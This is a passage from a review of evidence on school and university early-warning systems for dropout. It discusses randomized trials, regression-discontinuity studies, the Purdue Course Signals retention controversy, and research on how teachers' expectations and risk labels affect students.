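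REL Midwest, a federally funded research laboratory, reports that only two schools carried out the programme's full process to a moderate or high degree and that eight stopped during the year. Staff had too little time and trouble importing data, and new team members had to catch up.

The EWIMS schools were more likely than the control schools to have a team responsible for at-risk students. But they did not review data more often, offer more help, or offer different kinds of help. This makes the fall in absences hard to explain. The teams may have directed the same help to students who needed it more. Teachers may also have become more reluctant to fail students once they knew that someone was counting failures.

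The trial's lead investigator, Jessica Heppen, said in AIR's *New Study Shows Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System Helps Get Students* that schools got better results even with limited implementation. AIR publishes the guidance for the process it tested, though random assignment limits how much this could have influenced the outcome. The trial ended after a year, so it could not measure effects on graduation.

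### Teams with a facilitator in 41 schools

*An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested a more intensive version in 41 high schools and looked at attendance and course passing. The original plan, in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012), was to recruit 40 Alabama schools with graduation rates below 80% and follow their ninth-graders.

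Under the plan, teachers, counsellors and other staff would meet every two weeks. A school-based facilitator would bring each student's updated attendance, behaviour and grades, lead the discussion of students with warning signs, and check at later meetings whether those students had received the agreed help. Coaches from Johns Hopkins would train the facilitators and teams. Each school would do this for two years.

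One might expect so much support to produce larger gains than EWIMS did. Perdomo and colleagues write that the trial instead reached similar conclusions to the EWIMS trial, whose findings they sum up as a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on other outcomes. (That summary leaves out the fall in course failures.)

One possible reason is that the flags came from Alabama's own early-warning system. If the control schools had the same flags, the trial measured only what the teams and facilitators added. The facilitators and coaches may also have differed in what they did. Marcia Davis, one of the researchers, told Education Week (2024) that the effective coaches in her studies checked in with students as well as analysing data with teachers, and "knew all the kids' names."

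### Half a day's training in Guatemala

By far the largest of these trials took place in Guatemala, where about a third of pupils leave school between sixth and seventh grade. Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman (2021), in *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, randomly divided 4,000 public primary schools into four equal groups. The first group received nothing, the second received training, the third received training and a list of pupils at high risk, and the fourth received the training, the list and five monthly reminders.

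The half-day training concentrated on what to do. Principals and sixth-grade teachers learned how much more Guatemalans earn if they stay in school, and used role play to practise explaining this to pupils. The trainers told them which scholarships existed and where to find the forms, and urged them to help poor families fill them in. They took home a 13-page guide, and each principal received a letter from the education minister. The trainers told all three groups to concentrate on pupils at risk, and to use their own judgement if they had no list.

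The education ministry had reason to doubt school staff's judgement about which pupils would drop out. Under an earlier scheme, principals and teachers flagged fewer than 5% of the pupils who went on to drop out at this point, while the model behind the new list identified 82%. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because each flag under the old scheme created extra paperwork for the school, which gave staff a reason not to flag pupils.

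Across the three programme groups, dropout fell by 1.3 percentage points from about 36% (standard error 0.4 points, 95% interval roughly 0.5 to 2.1), so about 13 more pupils in every 1,000 stayed in school. The programme cost $2.91 a pupil, or around $220 for each additional pupil who stayed.

Some schools missed the training, and others obtained the guide without being invited. About 81% of programme schools and 32% of control schools reported having the guide. Haimovich and colleagues estimate that dropout fell by 3.1 percentage points in schools that took part because of the lottery, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.7.

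The result depends on statistical adjustment more than is ideal for such a large trial. The programme schools happened to start with higher dropout than the control schools, so the researchers compared each school with its own record from the year before. The unadjusted estimate is similar, at 1.0 point, but its standard error of 1.8 is too large to show an effect. The researchers also ran the same analysis on the year before the programme began and, as expected, found no difference. However, the paper reports a standard error of 0.000 for that estimate, compared with 0.004 for the main result from a similar number of pupils, so the table probably contains a mistake.

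The researchers registered the trial only in April 2019, almost a year after the training (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019, *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention*). But the registry entry lists dropout first among the outcomes, which makes it less likely that they chose the measure because it gave a good result.

### From yellow to red in Wisconsin

The American trials ended too soon to measure graduation. Wisconsin's DEWS ran for long enough, but the state gave it to every district at once, which left no control group. Perdomo and colleagues used its colours instead. A pupil's label changed from yellow to red at a score of about 75.5 and from green to yellow at about 81.5, with lower scores meaning higher risk. For the first boundary they proceeded as follows:

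1. They kept only pupils in districts that had logged in to see the scores at least once a year.
2. Among these, they kept the 1,888 pupils within one point of the boundary, with scores from about 74.5 to 76.5.
3. They fitted one straight line to the graduation rates of the red pupils and another to those of the yellow pupils, because graduation rises with the score even over so short a range.
4. They measured the gap between the two lines at the boundary itself.

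The last two steps are a single regression:

chance of graduating on time = α + τR + γd + βdR,

where d is the pupil's distance from the boundary, and R is 1 for a red pupil and 0 for a yellow one. The slope is γ on the yellow side and γ + β on the red side. The remaining term, τ, is the jump at the boundary, which is the estimated effect of a red label.

| Change of label | Pupils | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% interval |
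|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Both estimates suggest a benefit, but both confidence intervals include zero. If a red label had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. At the usual level of confidence, the study rules out an average gain in the graduation rate of more than about 12 points for pupils at the red boundary, and an average loss of more than 2. A smaller gain, no effect or a slight loss all remain possible.

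Perdomo and colleagues point out that a 75% interval, from 0.8 to 8.7 points, excludes zero. But one in four such intervals do not contain the true value, and with this many pupils the method could reliably detect only effects of about ten points or more. The researchers compare a gain of 5 points to moving a pupil from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th. That would be a surprisingly large effect for a change of colour on a website, and the true effect is probably smaller.

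The estimate also doesn't measure the effect on a pupil with a score of 40, whom staff would probably have worried about anyway, and it doesn't capture every way DEWS could help. If a counsellor ignored the colours and worked up from the lowest score, pupils on either side of the boundary would get the same attention, and the estimate would be close to zero even if the list were useful. Even if every pupil rated red gained 4.8 points, Wisconsin's graduation rate would rise by only about half a point, because 11% of pupils were rated red.

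### Absence flags in Pasco County

Yusuf Canbolat, an analyst for the Pasco County schools in Florida, used the same method on the district's attendance flags. His data covered 2020–21 and 2021–22, when 28% of pupils were "at risk" (at least 7 absences) and 16% were "off track" (at least 18). Each flag prompted teachers and social workers to contact the family and stress that attendance was important. The Center for Education Policy Research at Harvard University reports that neither flag had any overall effect.

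The flag did cut chronic absence among off-track pupils from better-off families, from 5.9% to 4.0%, according to the Harvard centre. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from Indiana University, puts the fall at 1.3 points, or 22%. Poorer pupils did not benefit, and they made up four-fifths of the off-track group, according to KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school*.

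Canbolat argues that calls and letters work when a family has the means to respond. A parent with a car and a flexible job can act on a reminder, while a family without stable housing needs more than the name of a counselling centre. He also told KQED that the schools had too many flagged pupils to deal with and concentrated on the worst cases, which may be why the "at risk" flag did not help anyone. The study covers one district during the pandemic, so the flags may have worked less well than usual.

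### Oregon and Washington State

A weaker design compares schools that chose a system with similar schools that did not. In 2018–19, Oregon gave districts money to reduce dropout and prepare students for work or college, and many spent some of it on early-warning systems. In *First-Year Effects of Early Indicator and Intervention Systems in Oregon*, Sepanik, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared 65 of these districts with 29 that spent the money on other things, such as vocational courses. They used each group's trend over the previous five years to project its results, then measured how far the actual results differed from the projection.

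Chronic absence was 3.5 points below the projection in districts with the systems and 0.3 points above it in the others, an estimated reduction of 3.9 points (figures are rounded). This is very close to the EWIMS result. The estimated reduction was 5.1 points in tenth grade, 6.4 in eleventh and 4.4 in twelfth, though the twelfth-grade figure could be due to chance. It was only 0.3 points in ninth grade, even though schools often introduce these systems there first. The systems had no detectable effect on credits or test scores. Suspensions and expulsions in ninth grade were 2.8 points higher than expected, mostly because they fell in the comparison districts.

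A simple before-and-after comparison of mathematics results could easily mislead. In districts with the systems, 31% of eleventh-graders reached the state standard, against a projected 26%. Sepanik and colleagues attribute this to a statewide shift, because they saw a similar rise in the other districts. However, their results table presents the 5 points as the difference between the two groups, which doesn't fit that explanation. The difference was not statistically significant in any case. The pandemic prevented them from finding out what staff in either group had done.

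In a pilot in five Washington State high schools, teachers met with a coach one to three times a month to review a dashboard of ninth-graders. *Do Early Warning Systems Help High School Students Stay on Track* (Knight, Duncheon and colleagues, 2023) compared these schools with 48 others in the same counties, using results up to 1 March 2020 to avoid the effects of school closures. More ninth-graders in the pilot schools passed all their courses, especially among low-income students and English learners, but attendance hardly changed. Oregon's results showed nearly the reverse pattern. Five schools are too few to establish whether warnings improve results, and teachers may also grade students more generously after discussing them with colleagues.

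### Chicago's ninth-grade effort

Supporters of early-warning systems most often point to Chicago. Researchers at the University of Chicago had found that graduation could be predicted well from whether a ninth-grader was "on track", meaning the student had earned at least five full-year credits and failed no more than one semester of a core subject. The school district began to hold high schools responsible for the share of ninth-graders on track, and schools received lists of students who were falling behind while there was still time to pass the course. That share rose from 57% in 2007 to 82% in 2013, according to the same researchers, and graduation rates also rose.

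Chicago's gain of 25 points is far larger than any in the trials. It is a citywide before-and-after difference with no control group, and Chicago changed much else about its high schools during those years. Some of the rise may also reflect easier marking, because teachers decide whether a student passes and principals had a strong reason to want fewer failures. The rise in graduation only partly eases this concern, since graduation also depends on passing courses.

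Still, Chicago's approach differed from Wisconsin's in ways that could matter. Its measure covered the current year's courses, and a teacher could respond within days by calling home or giving a student time to make up missing work. Principals also had to answer for the result. Chicago's experience is a good reason to test that combination in a trial, but it can't show how much of the 25 points came from the lists.

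### The list or the help

Guatemala's trial comes closest to separating the effect of the prediction from that of the support. The training alone cut dropout by 1.5 points, the training and list by 1.1, and the training, list and reminders by 1.3. Each figure has a standard error of 0.5, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

At face value, the list added nothing. Because the groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between the first two should also be about 0.5 points. The list could therefore have lowered dropout by up to about a further 0.6 points, or raised it by up to 1.4. Only 62% of the schools in the second group reported receiving the list, so any effect in schools that used it could be somewhat larger. The reminders may have failed simply because they were too frequent and confusing, as principals said in focus groups.

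The list may have changed who got help. Before the programme, principals thought boys were 50% more likely than girls to drop out, when they were actually 13% less likely. In schools with training alone, dropout fell by 3.2 points among boys and not at all among girls. In schools that also had the list, dropout fell equally for both. Haimovich and colleagues call this suggestive, and a comparison of subgroups within one trial can't establish more than that. But predictions could plausibly correct mistaken beliefs about which students are in trouble, even if they don't increase the total amount of help.

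Diplomas Now, an American programme, combines early-warning data with extra adults in schools who work with flagged students. MDRC, a research organisation, found that it raised the share of sixth- and ninth-graders with no warning signs, meaning attendance above 85%, fewer than three days of suspension or expulsion, and passing grades in English and mathematics. The improvement was modest despite the substantial support, and Sepanik and colleagues note that the evaluation found no effect on attendance, behaviour or course results taken separately.

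The evidence suggests that support improves results more than prediction does, but it is not decisive. Schools in Guatemala improved without a list of at-risk pupils, while most flagged pupils in Pasco County got little help beyond contact with their families and did not improve. However, absences fell in the EWIMS schools even though they offered no more help than the control schools. No trial gave schools a list without training them to use it, so the trials cannot show the effect of prediction alone.

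## Whether warnings improve results in colleges and universities

Universities can test warnings more easily than schools can, because they can email one student and not another in the same lecture hall. But university students can respond in ways that school pupils usually can't, by dropping a course or putting off the exam. If struggling students do this, a study that measures only the marks of those who remain can show an improvement even when nobody has learned more.

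### Purdue's traffic lights

For several years the best-known evidence for warnings in higher education came from Course Signals, a system Purdue University built to predict whether a student would succeed in a particular course. Its model combined the student's marks so far, activity on the course website and background, including earlier grades. The system gave each student a red, yellow or green light, which instructors used to decide whom to contact and what to advise.

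Pistilli, Arnold and Bethune, who worked on the system, reported their results in EDUCAUSE Review in July 2012. By then, more than 100 courses had used it.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Retained after one year | Retained after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.4% | 69.4% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.6% | 93.2% |

In September 2013, Purdue said in a press release that taking two Signals courses raised graduation rates by 21%, and called two "the magic number". Mike Caulfield, an education blogger, quoted the release in *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (Hapgood, 2013) and noted that in Purdue's earlier data, students who had taken one Signals course stayed enrolled at a slightly lower rate than students who had taken none. It is possible, but unusual, for a program to have no effect after one course and a large effect after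 two.

In the pilot years, taking one course that used the system seemed to help nearly as much as taking two. Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope* reports that when Caulfield compared students who entered in 2007 with those who entered in 2009, the effect had "disappeared completely". By 2009, many more courses used the system.

Caulfield argued that Purdue had reversed cause and effect. A student who leaves at Christmas takes half as many courses as one who stays all year, so has half as many chances to take a Signals course. He compared this to car accidents. People who have had many accidents have lived longer, on average, than people who have had few, because they have had more years in which to have an accident.

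### A simulation in which the warnings do nothing

Suppose 1,000 students enter a university, and 20% leave after the autumn semester whatever courses they take. The rest finish the year and return for the next one. Few courses use Signals in the pilot year, but many use it later, often in introductory subjects that run through both semesters.

| Signals courses on the year's timetable | Pilot year: students | After expansion: students |
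|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 300 |
| Autumn only | 90 | 150 |
| Spring only | 90 | 150 |
| Both semesters | 20 | 400 |

The 200 students who leave never take their spring courses. If the university sorts students by the number of Signals courses they actually took, it gets the following results.

| Signals courses taken | Pilot year: students | Returned | After expansion: students | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
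| None | 818 | 78% | 330 | 73% |
| One | 166 | 87% | 350 | 69% |
| Two | 16 | 100% | 320 | 100% |

In the pilot year, taking one Signals course appears to raise the return rate by nine points. After the expansion, taking one appears to lower the rate by four points, while taking two appears to raise it greatly. The one-course group now includes 80 students who would have taken Signals courses in both semesters but left before the second one. Students can take two only if they stay for the spring, so everyone in the two-course group returns.

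The university could avoid the mistake by sorting students by their autumn timetable, which they all had before anyone left. The return rate would then be 80% with or without Signals. Caulfield suggested another remedy, comparing only students who had finished the first year.

Alfred Essa, who worked on analytics at the publisher McGraw-Hill, turned Caulfield's idea into a full simulation. According to e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless*, he replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate" and got much the same pattern as Purdue. Pistilli defended the work as "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" in remarks to Inside Higher Ed that downes.ca reproduces, but such an analysis could not separate the two explanations.

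The simulation doesn't prove that Course Signals had no effect on retention. In EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013), Caulfield guessed that a corrected analysis would find a positive effect well below 21%. He also stressed that the criticism did not apply to Purdue's findings on grades.

Those findings came from comparing a Signals course with the same course under the same professor in an earlier year. The share of A and B grades rose from 56% to 65% in psychology, from 70% to 81% in agronomy and from 30% to 57% in statistics. The rise in statistics is so large that it is hard to attribute to traffic-light warnings. The statistics class had also shrunk from 486 students to 297, and a change in the exam or in who enrolled could produce a rise of that size. Caulfield pointed out that even if the warnings did raise grades, students may have made time for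 the extra study by neglecting their other courses.

People kept repeating the retention claim after it was criticized. Feldstein (2014), in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals*, noted that the American broadcaster NPR had reported in July 2014 that Purdue's system raised the chance of staying another year from 83% to 97%. Researchers were still citing Purdue's retention results in 2023 without mentioning the criticism.

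### Emails from instructors at four colleges

The Open Academic Analytics Initiative set out to build and test an open-source version of Course Signals. *Early Alert of Academically At-Risk Students* (Jayaprakash, Moody and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project trained a model at Marist College in New York State and used it in 2012 at two community colleges and two historically Black universities. The researchers assigned each course to one of three groups. In one group, instructors emailed students who seemed to be in trouble. In another, instructors sent the same emails and gave the students access to an online support site with study materials, a student mentor and professional staff. Students in the control group got no messages.

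Instructors received a list of at-risk students a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the semester, and chose whom to email. A typical message began by saying that the instructor was "becoming worried about your ability to complete this class successfully", then suggested office hours or a tutor.

| At-risk students, both semesters | Number | Average final mark |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 277 | 70.8 |
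| Email and support site | 254 | 71.1 |
| No message | 165 | 66.3 |

The support site added almost nothing. The emails appear to have raised marks by about four and a half points, which is statistically significant if each student counts as a separate observation. But the researchers assigned whole courses rather than individual students, so the true uncertainty is greater. For the spring semester alone, the paper reports a highly significant gain, but the difference was 2.3 points and the printed standard errors imply a standard error of 1.6 points for that difference, so it would not be significant.

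Warned students also withdrew from their courses more often. The paper gives withdrawal rates of 20.9% for warned students and 13% for the control group in spring, and 25.6% and 14.1% in autumn. It also gives 25.6% and 14.1% for the two semesters combined. These figures can't all be right, because the combined rate has to fall between the rates for the two semesters. Warned students withdrew more often in both semesters, so the misprint affects only the size of the gap.

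The withdrawals could account for the higher marks. At the reported rates, about 86 of every 100 students in the control group finished, compared with 74 in the warned group. If the averages leave out students who withdrew, and the 12 or so extra students who left would have scored around 35, their departure would raise the average from 66 to 71 even if no one learned more. Withdrawing may still have been sensible for some of them, since at many colleges an early withdrawal harms a student's record less than a fail.

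The way Jayaprakash and colleagues defined the groups also affects both results. They counted students as warned if they had received at least one message, while the control group consisted of students whose average risk was medium or high across all three reports. A student who had one bad month and recovered could therefore count as warned but probably not as a control, which makes the emails look more effective. A student who withdrew in the first weeks may have had no three-report average and so may be missing from the control group, which makes the emails look worse for withdrawals. As at Purdue, how long students stayed may have affected which group they were in.

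The model scored students in all three groups, so the trial tested the message and not the prediction. Its most useful finding, mentioned only in passing, may be that students tended to improve after a single message or not at all. Very few who ignored the first message improved after the second or third.

### German warning emails

In *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance*, Klenke, Massing and colleagues studied a 2019 statistics course at the University of Duisburg-Essen. A model trained on students from two years earlier used three online tests to estimate each student's chance of passing. In early June, eight weeks before the first exam date, the lecturers emailed students whose chance was below 40%, with a sterner version for those with the lowest chances. The lecturers also considered homework activity, so the cut-off didn't decide every case. The researchers adjusted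 for this when they compared students on either side of the cut-off.

The email raised scores on a 60-point exam by an estimated 0.19 points, based on 126 students near the cut-off. The standard error was 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of more than 9 points to a gain of nearly 10. The study could therefore have missed an effect large enough to change many students' grades.

It also covers only students who took an exam, as 183 of the 608 who received a warning did. Many of the rest may never have followed the course, since the platforms were open to anyone, but Klenke and colleagues think the email may have led weaker students to postpone the exam. If it did, the marks of those who took the exam don't properly measure the email's effect. Students also had plenty of other feedback, and those who had failed three online tests had little to learn from an email about them.

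A randomised trial at another German university provides better evidence on what students do after such an email. *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades. Inactive students did not respond. In degree programmes with a fixed structure, the chance of dropping out rose slightly, perhaps because students can't easily postpone one exam without falling behind on the rest.

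This appears to be the trial in the registry entry Berens (2025), in *FragSte*, which planned for 1,600 students and ran from March 2018 to June 2019. The researchers registered it in March 2025, almost six years after it ended. The entry lists study performance as the main outcome and specifies no subgroups in advance. With enough subgroups, some will show an effect by chance, so the overall result is more trustworthy than the subgroup results. Still, fewer exams with better grades is what one would expect if a warning made students more realistic about their workload, and it fits the withdrawals in the American trial.

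Junker, Deschle-Prill and colleagues (2026) describe a physics course at Rosenheim Technical University of Applied Sciences that combines exam predictions and motivational emails with coaching from other students. To find out which part matters, a university would have to give some students only the emails and others both the emails and the coaching.

### A dashboard for students

Some universities show the prediction to students directly. In 2015 a Dutch university of applied sciences randomly gave half of its 556 first-year computing students a dashboard for an eight-week programming course. It displayed a predicted grade, a prediction of pass or fail, and the student's online progress beside the average for their year group. These students also received a weekly email with a link to the dashboard. The other half took the same course without it.

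About three-quarters of the students who were offered the dashboard opened it at least once. Nearly 200 used it in the second week, but only about 75 a week used it from the fourth week on. Their interest faded much as the Open University tutors' interest had.

Access to the dashboard raised scores on online quizzes by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. It also raised scores on practice exercises. It did not lead students to complete more practical assignments, and it had no detectable effect on exam marks or the chance of passing. The trial was only large enough to detect an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations or more on the exam, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

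With the dashboard, students on the software engineering track did better in the exam, while those studying game development did somewhat worse. The researchers suggest that the future software engineers cared more about programming. They may be right, but they compared five tracks, and two opposite results are weak evidence for any explanation.

The dashboard study comes closer than the email trials to testing the effect of the prediction itself, since the dashboard offered no tutoring. But the dashboard also included reminders and a comparison with classmates, so the gain in quiz scores could have come from the prediction, the reminders or the comparison.

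### Phone calls from staff

A call from a person might work better than an email, which a student can easily delete. TASO commissioned two English universities to test this because there was little causal evidence on such interventions, and almost none from Britain, according to its *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* (2024).

TASO's *Learning analytics Randomised controlled trials (Nottingham Trent University)* (2023) describes a trial in autumn 2022 that used the university's existing no-engagement alerts. A support team tried up to twice to call half the students with an alert, and the others got an email inviting them to ask for a call. TASO's *Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) describes a trial with students who were flagged after 14 days with no activity online or in class. All of them got an email about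 support services, and half also got a text message and a call.

| | Nottingham Trent: call | Nottingham Trent: email | Sheffield Hallam: email, text and call | Sheffield Hallam: email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged students | 1,045 | 1,162 | 256 | 258 |
| Engagement soon afterwards | 1.77 | 1.78 | 58% red | 58% red |
| Engagement later | 2.24 | 2.28 | 47% red | 45% red |
| Flagged again that term | 41% | 41% | 27% | 28% |

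Nottingham Trent rates engagement from 1 to 5, so higher is better. Sheffield Hallam's figure is the share of a student's ratings that were red, so lower is better. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

At Nottingham Trent, 41% of students in the call group answered, while only 3% of the email group asked for a call and then picked up. The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small benefit. At the top of the 95% interval, calls would have raised engagement in the first ten days by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. If that whole gain went to the students who spoke to someone only because the university rang them, it would be about 0.2 points each.

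These trials can't show whether alerts are better than no alerts, because every flagged student got some message. Engagement rose afterwards in all four groups, but regression to the mean would produce a rise anyway. The email and the call may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. The trials also didn't measure marks or progress to the next year. Sheffield Hallam recorded withdrawals during the term, but there were only five.

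Students' opinions would have suggested a better result. In an earlier Sheffield Hallam pilot with 228 students, only 6% thought that the call was not useful at all. Judging outreach by who responds to it is also misleading. Eastern Washington University's *Early Warning System (EWS)* page reports that students who engaged with its outreach were about 13 percentage points more likely to stay enrolled than others, which it counts as roughly 528 extra students retained and $4.57 million in tuition. But students who have already decided to leave are unlikely to return a call, so the outreach may not explain the difference. At Nottingham Trent, where calls were assigned at random, far more students in one group spoke to the support team, but that group's engagement was no higher.

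### A trial with no contact at all

Unlike the English trials, a small trial in New Zealand included a group that received no warning. *An Experimental Evaluation of a Proactive Pastoral Care Initiative* (Cameron and Siameja, 2015) describes the trial, which took place in an introductory economics course at the University of Waikato. The model used only information that a lecturer would have by the fourth week, such as tutorial attendance and online tests. The strongest predictor of failure was missing the third online test. Students who missed it had more than five times the odds of failing. In 2013 and 2014, Cameron and Siameja flagged 92 students and randomly assigned them to receive an email, an email and a phone call, or nothing.

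| Passed the course | 2013 | 2014 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 8 of 15 | 5 of 16 | 42% |
| Email | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 57% |
| Email and call | 7 of 15 | 9 of 14 | 55% |

In 2014, after adjustment for background, students who got a call scored 20 percentage points higher than those whom nobody contacted. In 2013, students who got a call scored slightly lower. A member of staff made the calls in 2013 and a senior student made them in 2014, and Cameron and Siameja conclude that new students respond better to someone closer to their own position. This idea is reasonable to test, but groups of 15 are too small to support it, because two or three students passing or failing for unrelated reasons would change the result.

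Over both years, the pass rate was 13 points higher with the email and call than with no contact, with a 95% interval of about −12 to +38 points. The pass rate was just as high with the email alone. The results are encouraging enough to justify a larger trial, particularly since the senior student needed no more than 12 hours for 14 students. The researchers put the cost at about NZ$69 for each failure avoided, but that estimate holds only if the 2014 result was real and would repeat.

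### Counsellors with and without risk scores

In all the trials of emails and calls, researchers used predictions to choose students and varied what happened next. A Dutch field experiment at a large university instead compared counselling for first-year students with and without information about each student's risk. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* reports that the system predicted at-risk students accurately, but that counselling that used it neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance.

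This is the most direct test of the prediction in higher education, and the result matches the one from Guatemala, where adding a list of pupils to the training made no detectable difference. Accuracy was evidently not the obstacle, and the researchers suggest that counsellors may need feedback that is easier to act on and guidance on what to do. These counsellors were already seeing students, so a university whose counsellors have free time but don't know whom to call might gain more from a list.

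### Intensive advising and Georgia State

Georgia State University in Atlanta is the example supporters of predictive advising cite most often. Its six-year graduation rate rose from 32% in 2003 to over 50% by the late 2010s. From 2012 its advisers used a system that checked students' records daily for some 800 warning signs, such as a poor mark in a course that matters for the student's degree. The university also hired dozens of advisers, gave small grants to students about to lose their places over unpaid fees, and changed how it taught introductory courses. As in Chicago, no one can tell from the rise how much the warning system or any of the other changes contributed.

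The results of a randomised trial led by Georgia State support a more cautious conclusion. Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS) covered about 10,000 low-income and first-generation students at eleven large public universities. Half received the usual advising. The other half also had an adviser who helped them plan their degree, followed their progress and contacted them when an alert appeared. Ithaka S+R, the research organisation that evaluated the trial, found no significant overall effect on students' progress. At Georgia State, however, students with the extra advising earned more credits and higher grades than the control group.

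One good result among eleven universities could be luck. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one university showed a statistically significant gain. Georgia State is a more believable exception than most, because it had designed the programme and had years of practice in responding to alerts. Its ordinary advisers already used predictions, so any real gain over the control students probably came from the additional advising and not from the scores.

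## What being labelled at risk does to students

Most of the trials found small effects or none. Flagging students may change little, or the help may do some good that is partly cancelled out by harm from the at-risk label.

A prediction about a student can change the outcome it predicts. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) contrasts this with a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. As Jim Soland wrote in Phi Delta Kappan in 2014, early-warning systems are meant to prevent the outcomes they predict. A student flagged as likely to fail might pass, for example, because a counsellor saw the flag and arranged a tutor.

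A prediction of failure can also be self-fulfilling. Teachers who see a flag may expect less of the student and give their time to others. Students who learn of the flag may expect less of themselves. Or an institution may use the label for something other than help, such as persuading the student to leave.

In 2014 Soland knew of no research on whether early-warning systems harm students in these ways, and there is still very little. Most of the evidence comes from research on other labels, such as test grades, and from experiments on teachers' expectations.

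### What teachers expect

The best-known experiment is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They told teachers at a California primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. In fact they had picked the names at random. A year later, the named pupils in the first two grades had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, but there was little difference among older pupils. (Soland's article gives the result the wrong way round.)

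Critics objected that the IQ test was unreliable for such young children and had produced some implausible scores. Rosenthal found no effect when he repeated the experiment at another school, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). Only slightly over a third of all replications found an effect. That is far more than the one in twenty that chance alone would produce, unless many failed replications went unpublished.

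How long teachers had known their pupils may explain some of the disagreement. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 of these experiments and found almost no effect when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks. If the same holds for risk scores, a flag would influence teachers most at the start of the year, when it also gives them the most new information.

Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the wider research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). They estimated that when a teacher's expectation of a student is one standard deviation too low, the student's results typically end up 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to between the 42nd and the 46th. The effects may be larger for students from stigmatised groups. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, describes the effects as "typically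 small but occasionally large".

The review also concludes that teachers' expectations may predict results mainly because they are accurate. In Soland's research, tenth-grade teachers predicted correctly whether a student would drop out 89% of the time, about as often as statistical models (88%). A flag can't lower a teacher's expectations much if the teacher already expects the student to fail. But the teachers were more likely to wrongly predict that Black and Latino students would drop out, while the models' mistakes for these students were more evenly balanced. A low risk score could raise a teacher's expectations for some of these students.

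The Pygmalion experiments tested only raised expectations, because researchers can't ethically persuade teachers that randomly chosen children will fail. Evidence on low expectations therefore comes mostly from observational studies. *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom* (Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,026 first-graders in 64 German classrooms. Pupils whose teachers expected too little of them did worse in reading, but not in mathematics. The reading result could also arise if teachers noticed problems that the researchers' tests had missed.

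Some experiments avoid the ethical problem by using an invented pupil. In one, the label "learning disability" lowered some of the teachers' long-term expectations, while "special learning needs" made them more willing to support the pupil's academic work. These results show only what teachers said about an invented pupil, but they suggest that the wording of a label matters.

### Showing staff an algorithm's score

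In the interviews for *Lost in Translation*, a researcher suggested that a teacher who sees a student's high risk score might spend more time with students who seem more likely to graduate. This was a prediction rather than an observation. No completed experiment seems to have randomized whether teachers saw a risk label and measured how they then treated the student.

Two trials of real early-warning systems provide indirect evidence about the effect of the label. Neither the list of at-risk pupils in Guatemala nor the risk scores given to counsellors at a Dutch university made a detectable difference to dropout. Large harm from the label is therefore unlikely in either place, unless an equally large benefit offset it. The Guatemalan trial could have missed a smaller harm.

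In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied the scores shown to American college admissions officers without deliberately putting any applicant at a disadvantage. They trained two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications to a selective university, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed widely.

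This suggests that professionals don't automatically accept the scores they see. But the admissions officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and they made one decision about each applicant instead of teaching them for a year. Lee and colleagues also cite research on courts in Virginia, where higher risk scores did lead judges to give longer sentences.

An experiment listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) may provide more direct evidence on teachers. Teachers see a profile of a student's absences, marks and behaviour, then grade a piece of the student's work. They grade and state their expectations again after learning how the student ranks academically. The profile resembles an early-warning dashboard, but the rank describes past work rather than predicting failure as a risk score does.

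### Labels that students see

Test grades offer better evidence on how students respond, because two students with almost the same score can get different labels. Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011) used this in *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions* to study low-income students in Massachusetts's urban schools. The state sorted mathematics scores into four labels: Warning (or Failing), Needs Improvement, Proficient and Advanced. The labels had no official consequences at the cut-offs they studied, and students could also see their exact scores.

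| Better label, compared with the one below | Grade | Change in college enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Needs Improvement | 8th | +2.1 points (p = 0.056) |
| Proficient | 8th | No effect found |
| Advanced | 8th | No effect found |
| Proficient | 10th | No effect found |
| Advanced | 10th | +5.1 points (p = 0.024) |

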